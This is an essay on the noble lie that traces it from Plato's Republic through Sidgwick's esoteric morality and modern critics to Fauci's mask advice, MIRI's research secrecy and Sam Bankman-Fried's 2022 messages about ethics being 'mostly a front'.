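# The noble lie, from Plato's Republic to honesty debates in effective altruism and AI safety

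## Plato's noble lie: the story, its purpose and how scholars read it

A noble lie is a falsehood that people in authority knowingly tell a society for its own good. The idea goes back to Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC in which Socrates, Plato's teacher, designs a just city. Socrates proposes that the founders give the citizens an invented account of where they came from. Readers still disagree about whether he means to deceive the citizens, but the phrase has become a general name for well-meant official falsehoods.

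In recent years the charge of noble lying has come up in two connected communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and careers. AI safety is research and policy work to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some people in both lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. On the simplest version of that view, a lie is right whenever it does enough good. This is one reason people read so much into the messages that the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried sent to a journalist in November 2022.

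A person can leave others with a false belief without lying. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient will probably die. If she tells him he will recover, she lies, because she says something she believes is false. If she keeps her opinion to herself, she withholds. If she talks at length about the few patients who survived, she practises selective emphasis, choosing true statements that draw attention away from what she expects. The patient may come away equally hopeful in all three cases. Plato's noble lie is of the first kind, and he also uses medicine to explain it.

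### The story in Book III

Scholars cite the passage as 414b–415d, after the page numbers of a Renaissance edition. By this point Socrates and his main conversation partners, Plato's brothers Glaucon and Adeimantus, have worked out how to educate the city's guardians and how to choose rulers from among them. The founders test candidates for years with hardship, fear and pleasure. They choose as rulers those who resist deception and temptation and never abandon the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. The other guardians become the rulers' soldiers, or auxiliaries, and farmers and craftsmen make up the rest of the city.

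Socrates then asks how the founders might contrive one of the "opportune falsehoods" he discussed earlier (in Paul Shorey's 1930 translation) to persuade the rulers themselves if possible, and otherwise everyone else. The timing is odd, because only a page earlier he had Glaucon agree that having a false belief is an evil, and the founders chose the rulers, whom he most wants to persuade, for being hard to fool. Socrates is uncomfortable and says he hardly knows where to find the audacity or the words.

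The founders will first tell the citizens that their upbringing was a kind of dream. While they thought they were at their lessons and exercises, they were under the ground, where the earth was shaping them and their weapons and equipment. When they were finished, the earth, their mother, sent them up. The story therefore obliges them to defend the land as they would a mother and nurse, and to think of the other citizens as brothers born of the same soil. Glaucon interrupts to say it is no wonder Socrates was so bashful about telling his lie.

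In the rest of the story, Socrates says that all the citizens are brothers, but the god who formed them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the auxiliaries, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children mostly take after their parents, but because everyone is kin, golden parents will sometimes have a silver child and silver parents a golden one, and the same holds for the other metals. The god therefore commands the rulers, first and above all, to watch over the mixture of metals in the young. If a son of theirs has bronze or iron in him, they must show no pity and put him among the craftsmen or farmers. If a craftsman's son has gold or silver in him, they must honour him and move him up. The story ends with an oracle that the city will be ruined once a man of iron or bronze is its guardian.

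Translators differ over one word in that final clause, which affects whether the rulers help spread the falsehood or believe it themselves. In Shorey's version, they act "alleging" that there is such an oracle. In the revised version of Allan Bloom's translation that Rachel Barney (2022) attached to *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'*, a handout for a talk in Oxford, they act "believing" it.

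Socrates ends by asking whether Glaucon sees any way to make people believe the tale. Glaucon answers that the first generation would not believe it, but their sons and all later generations would. Socrates is content with that, saying that even this much would make people care more for the city and for one another. The obvious explanation for Glaucon's answer is that the first citizens can remember going to school, while later ones will have heard the story since childhood.

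### The Greek

The usual label, *gennaion pseudos*, does not occur in Plato, as Edwin de Sterke points out in *Platons sogenannte ‹edle Lüge›*. Socrates asks for *gennaion ti hen*, "some one noble thing", and the accompanying verb, *pseudomenous*, describes the founders as speaking falsely. The noun appears earlier in the same sentence, in the plural, where he mentions the falsehoods that arise in case of need, and a Greek reader would easily have supplied it. The label is therefore a fairly accurate shortening of the sentence. But de Sterke is right that, grammatically, Socrates asks for a single noble falsehood from a class of useful ones and never calls the class noble.

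*Gennaion* means "well-born" and, by extension, "noble". The first meaning suits a tale about ancestry. Joseph Gonda, in *A New Interpretation of the Noble Lie*, counts thirteen uses of the word in the *Republic*. It describes people, animals, food and tyranny, among other things, but this is the only time it describes something that somebody asserts. The word also had a colloquial sense, "grand" as in "grand larceny". Malcolm Schofield (2007), in *The Noble Lie*, quotes an editor's note to that effect, so Plato's first readers may have heard "one whopping lie" as well as "one noble lie".

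*Pseudos* is harder to translate. It can mean a deliberate lie, a falsehood not meant to deceive, or a poetic invention, and translators who want to spare Plato embarrassment write "falsehood" or "fiction". Francis Cornford even wrote "bold flight of invention". Schofield thinks "lie" is exactly right, and the context supports him. Socrates knows that the citizens grew up above ground but wants them to believe otherwise, whereas readers of a novel know that it is fiction. He also refers back to an earlier discussion of lying by rulers.

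Plato drew the noble lie from older myths. Socrates calls the tale "Phoenician", which would have reminded Greeks of Cadmus, the Phoenician founder of Thebes, who sowed a dragon's teeth and saw armed men spring up from the ground. The metals come from the poet Hesiod, who describes races of gold, silver, bronze and iron that follow one another through time. Nardi (2025), in *Platone e lo ψεῦδος nella Repubblica*, reads the noble lie as a conscious rewriting of this material for education. Plato turns Hesiod's successive races into ranks within a single generation. He also extends birth from the soil, which Athenians boasted of, to the farmer and the cobbler, although Gonda notes that the traditional stories about it had an aristocratic bias.

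### The other lies Plato allows

The "opportune falsehoods" belong to a theory that Socrates sets out in Book II (382a–d), which distinguishes the lie in the soul from the lie in words. The lie in the soul is ignorance about the things that matter most, and gods and men alike hate it. The lie in words is only a copy of that ignorance, and Socrates lists three occasions when it may be useful: against enemies; to stop friends who, out of madness or folly, are about to do something wrong; and in stories about the distant past, where nobody knows the truth and the storyteller makes the false as much like the true as he can. Gods have no use for a lie in any of these cases, so they never lie.

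In Book III (389b–c) Socrates draws a political rule from the second occasion. If falsehood is a drug, only doctors should handle it. Likewise, only the rulers may lie, to enemies or to citizens, for the benefit of the city. A private citizen who lies to the rulers does something worse than a patient who misleads his doctor or a sailor who misleads his captain about the state of the ship. The rulers will punish any craftsman they catch lying.

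In Book V, the rulers use falsehood as a drug to control breeding (459c–460a). They want the best guardians to have children together as often as possible and the worst as seldom as possible, as breeders do with hunting dogs, and Socrates expects this to take "considerable use of falsehood and deception." The rulers will hold wedding festivals where guardians draw lots for partners, but they will rig the lots so that an inferior man who draws badly blames chance and not them. Only the rulers may know about the rigging, because otherwise the guardians would quarrel. Officials also dispose of the inferior parents' babies in secret.

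Scholars disagree about which of the three kinds of useful falsehood the noble lie is. Nardi classes it with stories about the past, which would make it the easiest to excuse, since a teller who does not know the truth can hardly be hiding it. Barney objects that the story tells the first citizens that their own education was a dream, and the founders know this is false. She classes it with the falsehoods used as medicine for friends who are about to do something mad, which here means failing to recognise their own kin. Barney's reading is more convincing, although the Cadmus part of the story does concern the distant past.

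### What the story is for

Karl Popper gave the most hostile reading. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attacked Plato as an enemy of free societies and treated the myth of the metals as racist propaganda with no basis in truth, as Catherine Rowett (2015) reports in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*. On this reading, Plato wants to pass off a man-made class order as natural. The British politician Richard Crossman had made a similar charge in 1937, according to de Sterke.

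Much in the text supports Popper's reading. The soldiers camp where they can best put down rebellion inside the city. Only the rulers judge which metal a person has, and a farmer who thinks they have misjudged his daughter has nobody to appeal to. But a caste order passes rank from parent to child, whereas the god's chief command requires rulers to demote their own sons if they are born with bronze or iron in their souls. A page after the story, Socrates also forbids the rulers to own land or touch gold and silver, because they already have the divine kind in their souls. They eat together and live on a fixed wage from the other citizens. This makes the story strange as propaganda for a ruling class, since the metaphor used to justify their power is also used to deny them property.

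It is less clear how much promotion there would be in practice. G. F. Hourani argued in 1949 that Plato's schooling is only for the guardian class, and he saw that this would make the promised movement between classes impossible. Rowett replies that the story itself implies a common schooling, because the young take on their metals during their education. She admits that Socrates later ranks the cobblers' training well below the guardians', and she has to suppose that the paths divide only after the metals begin to show. Gonda notes that the oracle threatens ruin if bronze men guard the city, but that there is no penalty for leaving a golden child among the farmers. A city that demoted strictly and promoted nobody would disobey the god but avoid the ruin the oracle threatens.

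Barney thinks that Popper's question is the wrong one to start from. She reads the story as addressed mainly to the rulers, and its main point as the god's command that they sort the young by what they are. Many readers, including sympathetic ones, assume instead that the story is aimed at the farmers and craftsmen, that its message is the ranking of the metals, and that it is meant to get the lower class to accept rule by its betters. Barney notes that Socrates says twice that he wants to persuade the rulers first or above all. She also argues that the story leads up to the god's command. The earth-birth makes everyone kin, and because they are kin, metals turn up in unexpected families, which is why the god gives this command. On her account, moving people up and down is the rulers' hardest duty, since it means acting against their own children, and the city will go under if they fail at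 it. That explains the warning against pity, which would be pointless in a speech to farmers.

It also explains why the story makes the citizens brothers. Schofield describes the noble lie as a charter myth, a story that gives a people its identity, and argues that believing it would give citizens strong motives to care for the city and for each other. Socrates says something similar at the end. Rowett doubts that this can be the whole purpose, because patriotic myths were familiar and so cannot explain Socrates' extreme embarrassment, and because a well-run city could give its citizens good reasons for loyalty without deceiving them. Barney's version partly answers this objection by connecting the two purposes, since rulers who see the farmers as family will find it less unthinkable to send a son to live among them.

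Gonda argues that the story contains only one lie, as Socrates' words "one noble lie" imply, and that it is the earth-birth. Glaucon makes his remark about lying after the earth-birth and before the metals, and Socrates does not correct him. The earth-birth falsely presents citizens as brothers by nature, when citizenship is a human convention. But Plato does believe the point of ranking the metals, which is that people differ in their fitness to rule and those who are fit should rule. Gonda's reading does not work literally, because Socrates also invents the metals, the god who mixed them and the oracle, and he treats the whole as a single tale. It works much better as a claim about the story's message. Barney reaches the same conclusion in a different way, by translating the story out of its imagery. She says that the part about different abilities is then true in Plato's view, as is the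 part about those abilities turning up in unexpected families. The part about natural kinship is still false, because the bond between citizens comes from their upbringing and from the story itself.

Rowett goes furthest in Plato's defence. In her reading, the "birth" from the earth is the moment at the end of schooling, around the age of eighteen or twenty, when a young person becomes a citizen. She takes the "dream" in the sense Socrates gives dreaming in Book V, mistaking a likeness for the real thing, as children do when they are raised on fine stories without philosophy. She links this to the Cave of Book VII, where prisoners underground watch shadows until a few of them climb out into the light. Rulers who have made that climb will recognise that they really were underground and dreaming, so they can teach the story without deceiving anyone. Glaucon doubts that the first generation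 would believe the story, and Rowett suggests that they would find the loss of inherited privilege hard to accept, rather than the biology.

The parallel with the Cave is striking and makes sense of Socrates' wish to persuade the rulers above all, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. Socrates' listeners in Book III have not yet heard of the Cave. He introduces the tale as one of the falsehoods he has already discussed, which include those that rulers give citizens as a drug. Rowett herself grants that most people will never see the meaning behind the imagery and will "just believe", while the philosophers understand. The philosophers may not be lying if they mean the tale in another sense, but they know that their listeners will take it in a sense that is false.

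The text mostly supports Barney and Schofield on the story's purpose, and Barney and Gonda on what is false in it. Popper is wrong about caste, but his objection to the deception holds, because a lie told for a good purpose is still a lie, and Plato does not claim otherwise.

### Four questions to ask of a noble lie

The earth-birth story and the marriage lottery are both lies told for the good of the city, yet most readers find the lottery much worse. Four questions help explain why, and none of them is specific to Greek cities.

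The falsehoods in the Republic differ in whether the teller knows they are false. Plato excuses people who tell ancient legends because nobody knows what happened. The city's founders don't have that excuse, since they know their story is false. The rulers may be excused if Socrates persuades them, because they will then pass the story on in good faith, and only the founders, by then long dead, will have lied. Whoever rigs the lots, however, must knowingly deceive people at every festival.

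For Plato, whether a lie is medicine or a crime depends on whether the teller holds authority. He justifies rulers' lies by comparing rulers to doctors, who may give drugs because they know what the drugs do. The justification therefore depends on the rulers' knowledge, and Plato spends much of the *Republic* describing an education that would produce people who have it. His argument does not justify lying by a ruler who lacks that knowledge, still less by someone who has neither the knowledge nor the office.

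Adeimantus complains that the guardians get little out of a city that is really theirs. Socrates answers that the founders aim at the happiness of the whole city, not of any one class. By that standard the noble lie does fairly well, since it requires the rulers to give up private property and sometimes their sons. The rigged mating lottery, by contrast, falls hardest on the people it deceives, who lose partners and children without knowing that anyone has decided against them.

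The lottery could not continue if citizens learned its secret, as Socrates acknowledges when he reserves that secret to the rulers. It is harder to judge whether the noble lie would still work if citizens knew about it. The rulers could publicly defend giving people work according to ability, whoever their parents are, and Socrates expects the first generation to live under that policy without believing the story about the earth. But citizens might stop feeling like brothers once they learned where the feeling came from, and Barney thinks Plato deliberately left open whether they would. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, later argued that a moral rule might be right even if it would clearly fail once it became public.

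## Later arguments for deceiving the public or not telling it

### Sidgwick on acts that are right only in secret

Plato excused rulers' lies by comparing them to medicine, which only doctors should give. Henry Sidgwick's argument for secrecy, in a book first published in 1874, applies to anyone who can judge the consequences of an act better than the people around him, whether or not he is a ruler.

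Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, begins with an easy case, in which a man lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. Utilitarians normally object to lies because they mislead particular people and weaken everyone's trust in what others say. Neither objection applies here, because misleading the questioner is useful, and if people stop believing what others say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret. If the lie is right for this man, it is right for any voter in his position, so he is following a more exact rule about lying, which he could state publicly.

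In the harder cases, the agent would not want others to copy him. Sidgwick says one person may be right to break a rule that most people must keep, just as a single traveller can safely cross a bridge that a marching army might break. He compares this with celibacy, which is harmless because few people choose it but would be a disaster if everyone did. People will go on marrying even if everyone agrees that celibacy is permissible, because the wish to marry does not rest on a moral belief. Sidgwick expects the aversion to lying, which does rest on a moral belief, to fade once people agree that anyone may lie when he likes. A private exception for lying therefore works only while most people think there are no such exceptions.

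Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. But if people generally believed that secrecy could make a bad act right, they would hide more of their wrongdoing, and social disapproval could not restrain it. He therefore argues that the opinion that secrecy can excuse an act should itself stay "comparatively secret". Philosophers call this esoteric morality, moral guidance that is right only if most people do not know of it. Sidgwick published the argument in a treatise, which is hard to reconcile with his advice.

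Sidgwick thought this permission was narrow because a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that his exception would do no harm. He also warned that concealment damages the person's own habit of telling the truth. He added that when a profession relaxes an ordinary moral rule for itself, the change usually serves its members' convenience rather than the community.

### Objections and a modern defence

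Bernard Williams gave Sidgwick's view its best-known name, "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he objects that it divides people into two classes and depends on most of them misunderstanding how their society works. A small elite understands the utilitarian reasons for moral rules and knows when to break them, while everyone else follows the rules without knowing what they are for.

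Some later utilitarians put both roles inside one person, who theorises in calm moments and otherwise follows ordinary moral feeling. Williams thinks this fails too. Honesty is useful partly because honest people value truth for its own sake, and someone who sees his own honesty as a means to an end will find it hard to keep valuing truth that way under pressure. Modern utilitarians don't govern colonies, so this objection fits them better than the one about class does.

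Sissela Bok's 1978 book *Lying* starts from the perspective of the people deceived. According to Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Bok argues that people who plan a lie find good reasons for it too easily, and that people who discover they have been lied to almost never accept those reasons. She therefore wants a person considering a lie to look first for a truthful alternative, and then to ask whether reasonable people in other positions would endorse the lie if they knew about it. Where possible, the person should put the case to some of them, including some with different loyalties.

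A deception can pass this test even if it would stop working once everyone knew about it. A surprise party is spoiled if the guest of honour hears of it, but hardly anyone objects to surprise parties. Sidgwick's secret exceptions are different, because he expects ordinary people to condemn such exceptions and wants them to keep doing so.

Bok's main political example is Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, in which he ran as the candidate of peace while his officials were preparing to escalate the war in Vietnam. According to her summary, quoted in The New York Review of Books, his side could argue that opponents might distort the plans, that there was no time to educate voters, and that the plans might still change. These reasons sound public-spirited, but the deception also helped Johnson win the election. Bok calls deceiving the people for their own sake "a self-contradictory notion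 in a democracy" unless they have genuinely consented to it. In a later television interview, titled *Sissela Bok*, she discussed Oliver North, a White House aide who admitted deceiving Congress in the Iran-contra affair. She told Bill Moyers she thought many Americans admired North and sided with him because he had lied to foreigners and politicians, and they did not ask who might be deceived next.

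The philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that anyone who accepts consequentialism, the family of views, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results, must also accept that secrecy can affect whether an act is right. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic, quotes one of their examples in *Singer and the Noble Lie* (Bet On It). A surgeon could let a patient die during brain surgery, without anyone suspecting her, and use his organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that killing him would be right if she could expect perfect secrecy, and say it seems monstrous because such cases are so rare. No real surgeon can expect perfect secrecy, so the example justifies very little in practice, but patients who read it learn something about how a surgeon with these views would reason.

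Singer gave a much milder example in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which Bet On It's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* reprints in part. Publicly asking people to give 10% of their income to the poor may raise more money than asking for everything they can spare, even if morality demands more than 10%. Singer agreed that this would be esoteric morality, but said he would explain the reasoning to anyone who questioned the figure. This is selective emphasis, not a lie, and it can still work after being explained publicly. Singer also said in the interview that very rich people should give more than a third of their income, so Caplan had gone too far in calling it "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good.

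Singer answers Williams by saying that the colonial assumption of superiority is objectionable but that esoteric morality does not depend on it. He is right that a secret exception does not require colonial rule, but it does require someone to decide, without hearing from other people, that they would misuse a truth he can handle. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker, whose own theory de Lazari-Radek and Singer attack, replies that moral rules must be fit for public teaching and for justifying one's conduct to others. He also notes that his opponents favour openness in most circumstances, so the two sides disagree only about the remaining cases.

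On 13 November 2022, two days after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, the philosopher Eric Schliesser made a more practical complaint in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*. He argued that utilitarians count the consequences of everything except their own doctrine. In his view, when utilitarian thinking contributes to a disaster, such as coercive eugenics, they blame bad practitioners or false beliefs and never the theory. He found this especially odd in people who keep debating how much they may deceive the public. One reader replied that eugenics counts as a disaster precisely because it made people miserable, which is a utilitarian judgment. This fairly defends utilitarianism as a standard for judging results, but Schliesser was complaining about what happens when people use it to decide what to do. Sidgwick did worry about misuse,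 but mainly by ordinary people who might calculate badly, and he had much less to say about misuse by the enlightened few.

### Why lies that each look worthwhile can add up to a loss

Invented numbers can illustrate one way the few can go wrong. Suppose a lie has a value of +1 if it stays hidden and −9 if it comes out, with a 5% chance of exposure. Its expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, so someone who considers it alone will tell it.

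Suppose that he and his colleagues tell forty such lies. The chance that all forty stay hidden is 0.95 to the fortieth power, or about 13%, so there is an 87% chance that at least one comes out. If one exposure destroys the gains from all forty and causes a one-time loss of 9, the expected total is 0.1285 × 40 − 0.8715 × 9, or about −2.7. Adding up forty separate estimates would give +20. On these assumptions, the expected total peaks at about +2.4 with ten or eleven lies and falls below zero at the twenty-eighth.

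The result assumes that each lie has an independent chance of exposure, and that all the lies depend on the same trust, so one exposure ruins the rest. If all forty were kept in a single archive with a 5% chance of leaking, they would be worth about +37.6. If each exposure spoiled only its own lie, +20 would be correct. Assuming that exposure cancels every past gain is also harsh, because a patient whose life a lie saved stays alive after the lie comes out. But the 5% is the liar's own estimate, and if the true figure is 10%, even a single lie is worth nothing.

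History is a poor guide to how often noble lies succeed. Walker told Singer that he could think only of noble lies that had backfired, perhaps because the successful ones stay hidden. Singer could not name a success offhand either, and cited the case for invading Iraq as another failure.

### Fauci's statements about masks

Walker's own example was official advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Critics often accuse Anthony Fauci, who was then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, of telling a noble lie about masks. In an interview that the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast on 8 March 2020, he said there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". He said a mask might block a droplet but did not give the protection people imagined, and that wearers kept touching their faces. He also said that public demand could leave too few masks for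 those who needed them. In early April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending cloth face coverings for the public. In June, when the financial news site TheStreet asked why officials had not recommended masks sooner, Fauci said they had been worried about supplies for health workers.

Many people took this as a confession. In *Educational Falsehoods*, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, Lepoutre (2025) treats it as settled that Fauci deliberately played down how well masks work. But on 5 February 2020 Fauci had written privately to Sylvia Burwell, a former US health secretary, that masks were mainly for infected people and that a typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping the virus out. This suggests that he believed much of what he said in March. He also said later that the evidence had changed as scientists learned how often people without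 symptoms spread the virus and that cloth coverings could help.

The case against him is that he cited the shortage when an interviewer asked for his reason, and that it sounds inconsistent to say that masks do little for the public but that nurses must have them. The apparent inconsistency has an innocent explanation, which is that nurses spend hours close to infected patients and know how to fit a medical mask. On balance, the evidence fits selective emphasis by someone with a low opinion of ordinary masks better than it fits a lie. He could also have used a truthful alternative of the kind Bok asks for, by saying that masks might help a little but that hospitals needed them more. He said part of this in March, but his blunt advice was easier to remember. Even if he did not lie, his later explanation made it look as though he had, which can also make people trust an official less.

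Lepoutre uses the case to ask whether experts may ever tell the public something they know is false. The physician Vinay Prasad and the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk had answered no, partly because people who discover a lie stop trusting the liar. Lepoutre shares their unease about Fauci but rejects the general rule. He defends "educational falsehoods", which give people one false belief to help them grasp a more important truth. In the 1980s, for instance, scientists found that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned badly. The word "hole" and a satellite image with exaggerated contrasts made the danger clear to people who knew nothing about the stratosphere.

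He allows such falsehoods only when the subject is urgent and complicated, the public knows little about it, and other influential voices are spreading confusion. The audience must also end up understanding more than it otherwise would, and someone besides the experts, perhaps a panel of randomly chosen citizens, should check how the experts use this permission. Falsely saying that masks don't work would fail these conditions even if it protected nurses, because people would know less about masks. As Lepoutre says, it would also use people who wanted to protect themselves as a means to someone else's goal.

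He replies that the truth can also damage trust. If people think disagreement is a sign of bad science, a panel that publishes its disagreements may lose their confidence. He admits that we cannot tell from existing studies which does more harm. The ozone example only partly supports him. The US Environmental Protection Agency now says openly that the "hole" is not really a hole, and this has done no obvious harm to its reputation. But the image would have kept much of its value if a caption had said so from the start. His other example, a climate panel that hides its members' disagreements to look more united, is much harder to defend to the people it misleads.

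### Information hazards and MIRI's secrecy

Experts sometimes face the opposite problem, a true statement that could do harm. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. His types include the data hazard, where the details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and the idea hazard, where the general idea is enough, such as using a fission reaction to power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when pointing to something already public helps a malicious reader pick it out. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression can have the same effect, since they show that somebody thinks the secret is valuable.

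Withholding a dangerous fact is not a noble lie, because nobody says anything false. The policy of withholding it can also be public. A government can say that it keeps bomb designs secret and explain why, and citizens can debate the policy without seeing the designs. Officials would be lying if they denied that the designs exist.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a strong claim from a weak one, because they can't examine the evidence. A researcher who says that his evidence is too dangerous to publish may be right, but he would say the same if the evidence were poor. He may not know himself whether it is poor, because researchers find their mistakes through outside criticism.

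The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, took this risk in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about how advanced AI might work, and Soares thought the same insights might help others build more powerful systems. He also said that researchers were shying away from ideas because they would first have to work out whether those ideas were safe to share, and that explaining the work to outsiders took time.

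Some donors and former staff were unhappy. The pseudonymous reviewer Larks, who surveyed AI-safety charities each year for donors, complained that the policy made MIRI's work very hard to evaluate. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, wrote in a 2021 essay that a culture of secrecy had begun there before the announcement. According to her, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. She said colleagues also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, arguing that discussing it could make AI come sooner. She later published similar work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. If her account is accurate, the secrecy covered arguments that would have benefited from criticism as well as technical results that might have been dangerous.

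In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme behind the policy had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This admission counts against the suspicion that they were using secrecy to protect their reputation. In 2024 MIRI made policy work and public communication its priorities, and in September 2025 Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. MIRI has released little of the earlier research, so outsiders still cannot tell whether the policy kept dangerous ideas from spreading or only hid unsuccessful ones.

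## Sam Bankman-Fried's messages and honesty in effective altruism

In November 2022, many effective altruists feared that Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest donors, had been much less cautious than Sidgwick about making secret exceptions to moral rules.

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. According to Táíwò and Stein's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, MacAskill recommended "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible to donate it. Bankman-Fried became a trader, took a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency for its own profit, and FTX, an exchange where customers traded and stored theirs. He said he would give away about 99% of his wealth, and his foundation became a major funder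 of EA projects.

FTX told customers that their deposits were safe while Alameda was spending them. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, FTX could not pay them. At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, accounting professor Peter Easton traced customers' money into investments, property, political donations and repayments of Alameda's loans. He calculated that at least $384 million of the $500 million invested in the AI company Anthropic came from customers, as White reports in *The FTX trial, day eleven*.

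### The messages of 15 November

Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist involved in EA, wrote to Bankman-Fried on 13 November, a few months after interviewing him. He answered late on 15 November, and they exchanged Twitter messages for more than an hour, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried says 'f\*ck regulators' in wide-ranging interview with Vox* (2022). Vox published much of the conversation the next day.

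Piper reminded Bankman-Fried that in the earlier interview he had said people should not do unethical things, even for a greater good. She asked whether that had been a public-relations answer. He replied, "man all the dumb shit I said", and then "it's not true, not really". He added that everyone pretends that perception reflects reality, and that some of the decade's most beloved people are "basically shams".

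Piper then asked, "so the ethics stuff - mostly a front?" and, in the same message, whether people simply like winners and hate losers. "Yeah," Bankman-Fried wrote. "I mean that's not *all* of it", but "it's a lot". He ranked being sketchy and losing as the worst outcome, and described being clean and losing as bad but not terrible. The best outcome was to win, and he typed question marks in place of a word for the winner's ethics.

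Piper asked whether he thought "unethical" was just a label people give to losers. He gave the example of Changpeng Zhao, the head of Binance, FTX's largest competitor. A month earlier, he wrote, people had treated Zhao as a warning against unethical behaviour, and now Zhao was a hero. He asked whether that was because Zhao was virtuous or because he had the bigger balance sheet. When Piper remarked that he had been very good at talking about ethics for someone who saw it all as a game, he said he had to be, because that was partly what reputations are made of. He then complained about "this dumb game we woke westerners play", and Fox News based its headline, *Progressive FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried admits ethical image an act*, on that complaint.

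Bankman-Fried did not confess to stealing. When Piper asked about his public claim that FTX never invested customers' deposits, he called it "factually accurate", apparently because Alameda had done the investing. He also said that he hadn't wanted to do "sketchy stuff", that each decision had seemed fine, and that he hadn't seen how much they added up to until the end.

After the article appeared, Bankman-Fried asked Piper to take it down. He said publicly that he had been "venting" to a friend and had not meant the messages to be public. Piper disputed that they were friends. She had also emailed him from her Vox address to say she was writing about what he had told her, and he had replied only to confirm that nobody had hacked his account. Vox disclosed that his family foundation had given her section of the site a grant for a project that was by then on hold.

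### What he might have meant

Readers on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, began arguing about the messages within hours. Eli Barrish asked whether Bankman-Fried meant that naive utilitarianism was true and his earlier statements had been a noble lie, or that ethics in general, including his involvement in EA, had been a front for making money. Barrish leaned towards the noble lie. A naive utilitarian breaks ordinary moral rules whenever his own estimate of the consequences favours it. In the summer, Bankman-Fried had instead professed to accept side constraints, moral rules that hold even when breaking them would seem to do more good.

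The order of the conversation supports him. Piper had just quoted Bankman-Fried's rule against doing wrong for a greater good, so "the ethics stuff" most naturally means that rule. In *Sadly FTX*, a long reconstruction published the day after the Vox article, Mowshowitz (2022) concluded that Bankman-Fried's whole ethical persona was a lie, except perhaps the naive utilitarianism.

Bankman-Fried had spoken openly about accepting extreme risks for a higher expected value. On a podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. He said he would, with some qualifications. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it is about 1.22 times the world's original value, but the chance that the world still exists is 0.51 to the tenth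 power, or about 0.12%. Someone who accepts that bet is at least capable of the reasoning that Barrish attributed to Bankman-Fried.

Bankman-Fried never says in the messages that he broke rules to help anyone, and the only reason he gives for talking about ethics is his reputation. Anyone who reads the messages as describing a noble lie has to infer the good motive from what he said and did elsewhere.

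Much of the press, including Al-Sibai in *Sam Bankman-Fried Admits the “Ethics Stuff” Was “Mostly a Front”*, instead took the "ethics stuff" to mean effective altruism itself. Bankman-Fried's remarks about shibboleths and being liked do sound as if he is describing a pretense. But in those remarks he mentions neither EA nor his donations, and he says the front was not all of it.

One Forum user posted Barrish's question separately, asking whether Bankman-Fried was a naive utilitarian who had gone too far or a "sociopath" who had used EA to launder his reputation. The user withdrew it after someone pointed out that both could be true. A person can sincerely want to help people in the distant future and still feel very little for the customers whose money he is spending.

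Others thought he was only describing how reputations work. Piper had asked two questions in one message, and his "yeah" may have answered the one about winners and losers. The example of Zhao fits this reading well, since it is about what the public admires, not what is right. But this reading doesn't explain his earlier "not true, not really", which was about his own stated principle. On the wording alone, he seems to have disowned the rule against doing wrong for a greater good, but left it unclear what he believed instead.

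### His later explanations

Bankman-Fried gave a different account in interviews later that month with the YouTuber Tiffany Fong and with Andrew Ross Sorkin of the *New York Times*. He said he had been talking about the gestures companies make to look good, and that he did care about causes such as preventing pandemics. He blamed FTX's collapse on bad accounting and poor risk management. A commenter on the Forum's *SBF interview with Tiffany Fong* noted that this account could still fit the first reading, in which only the rule-following was a pose, but doubted that his interviews were worth much as evidence.

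That doubt seems right. If he told each listener whatever he thought would help him at the time, he would have praised moral rules to a reporter writing a friendly profile, sneered at them when he was ruined, and explained the sneer away when prosecutors were closing in, whatever he really believed. So none of the three statements is strong evidence of his beliefs. White argues in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that he gave the whole round of interviews solely to stay out of jail.

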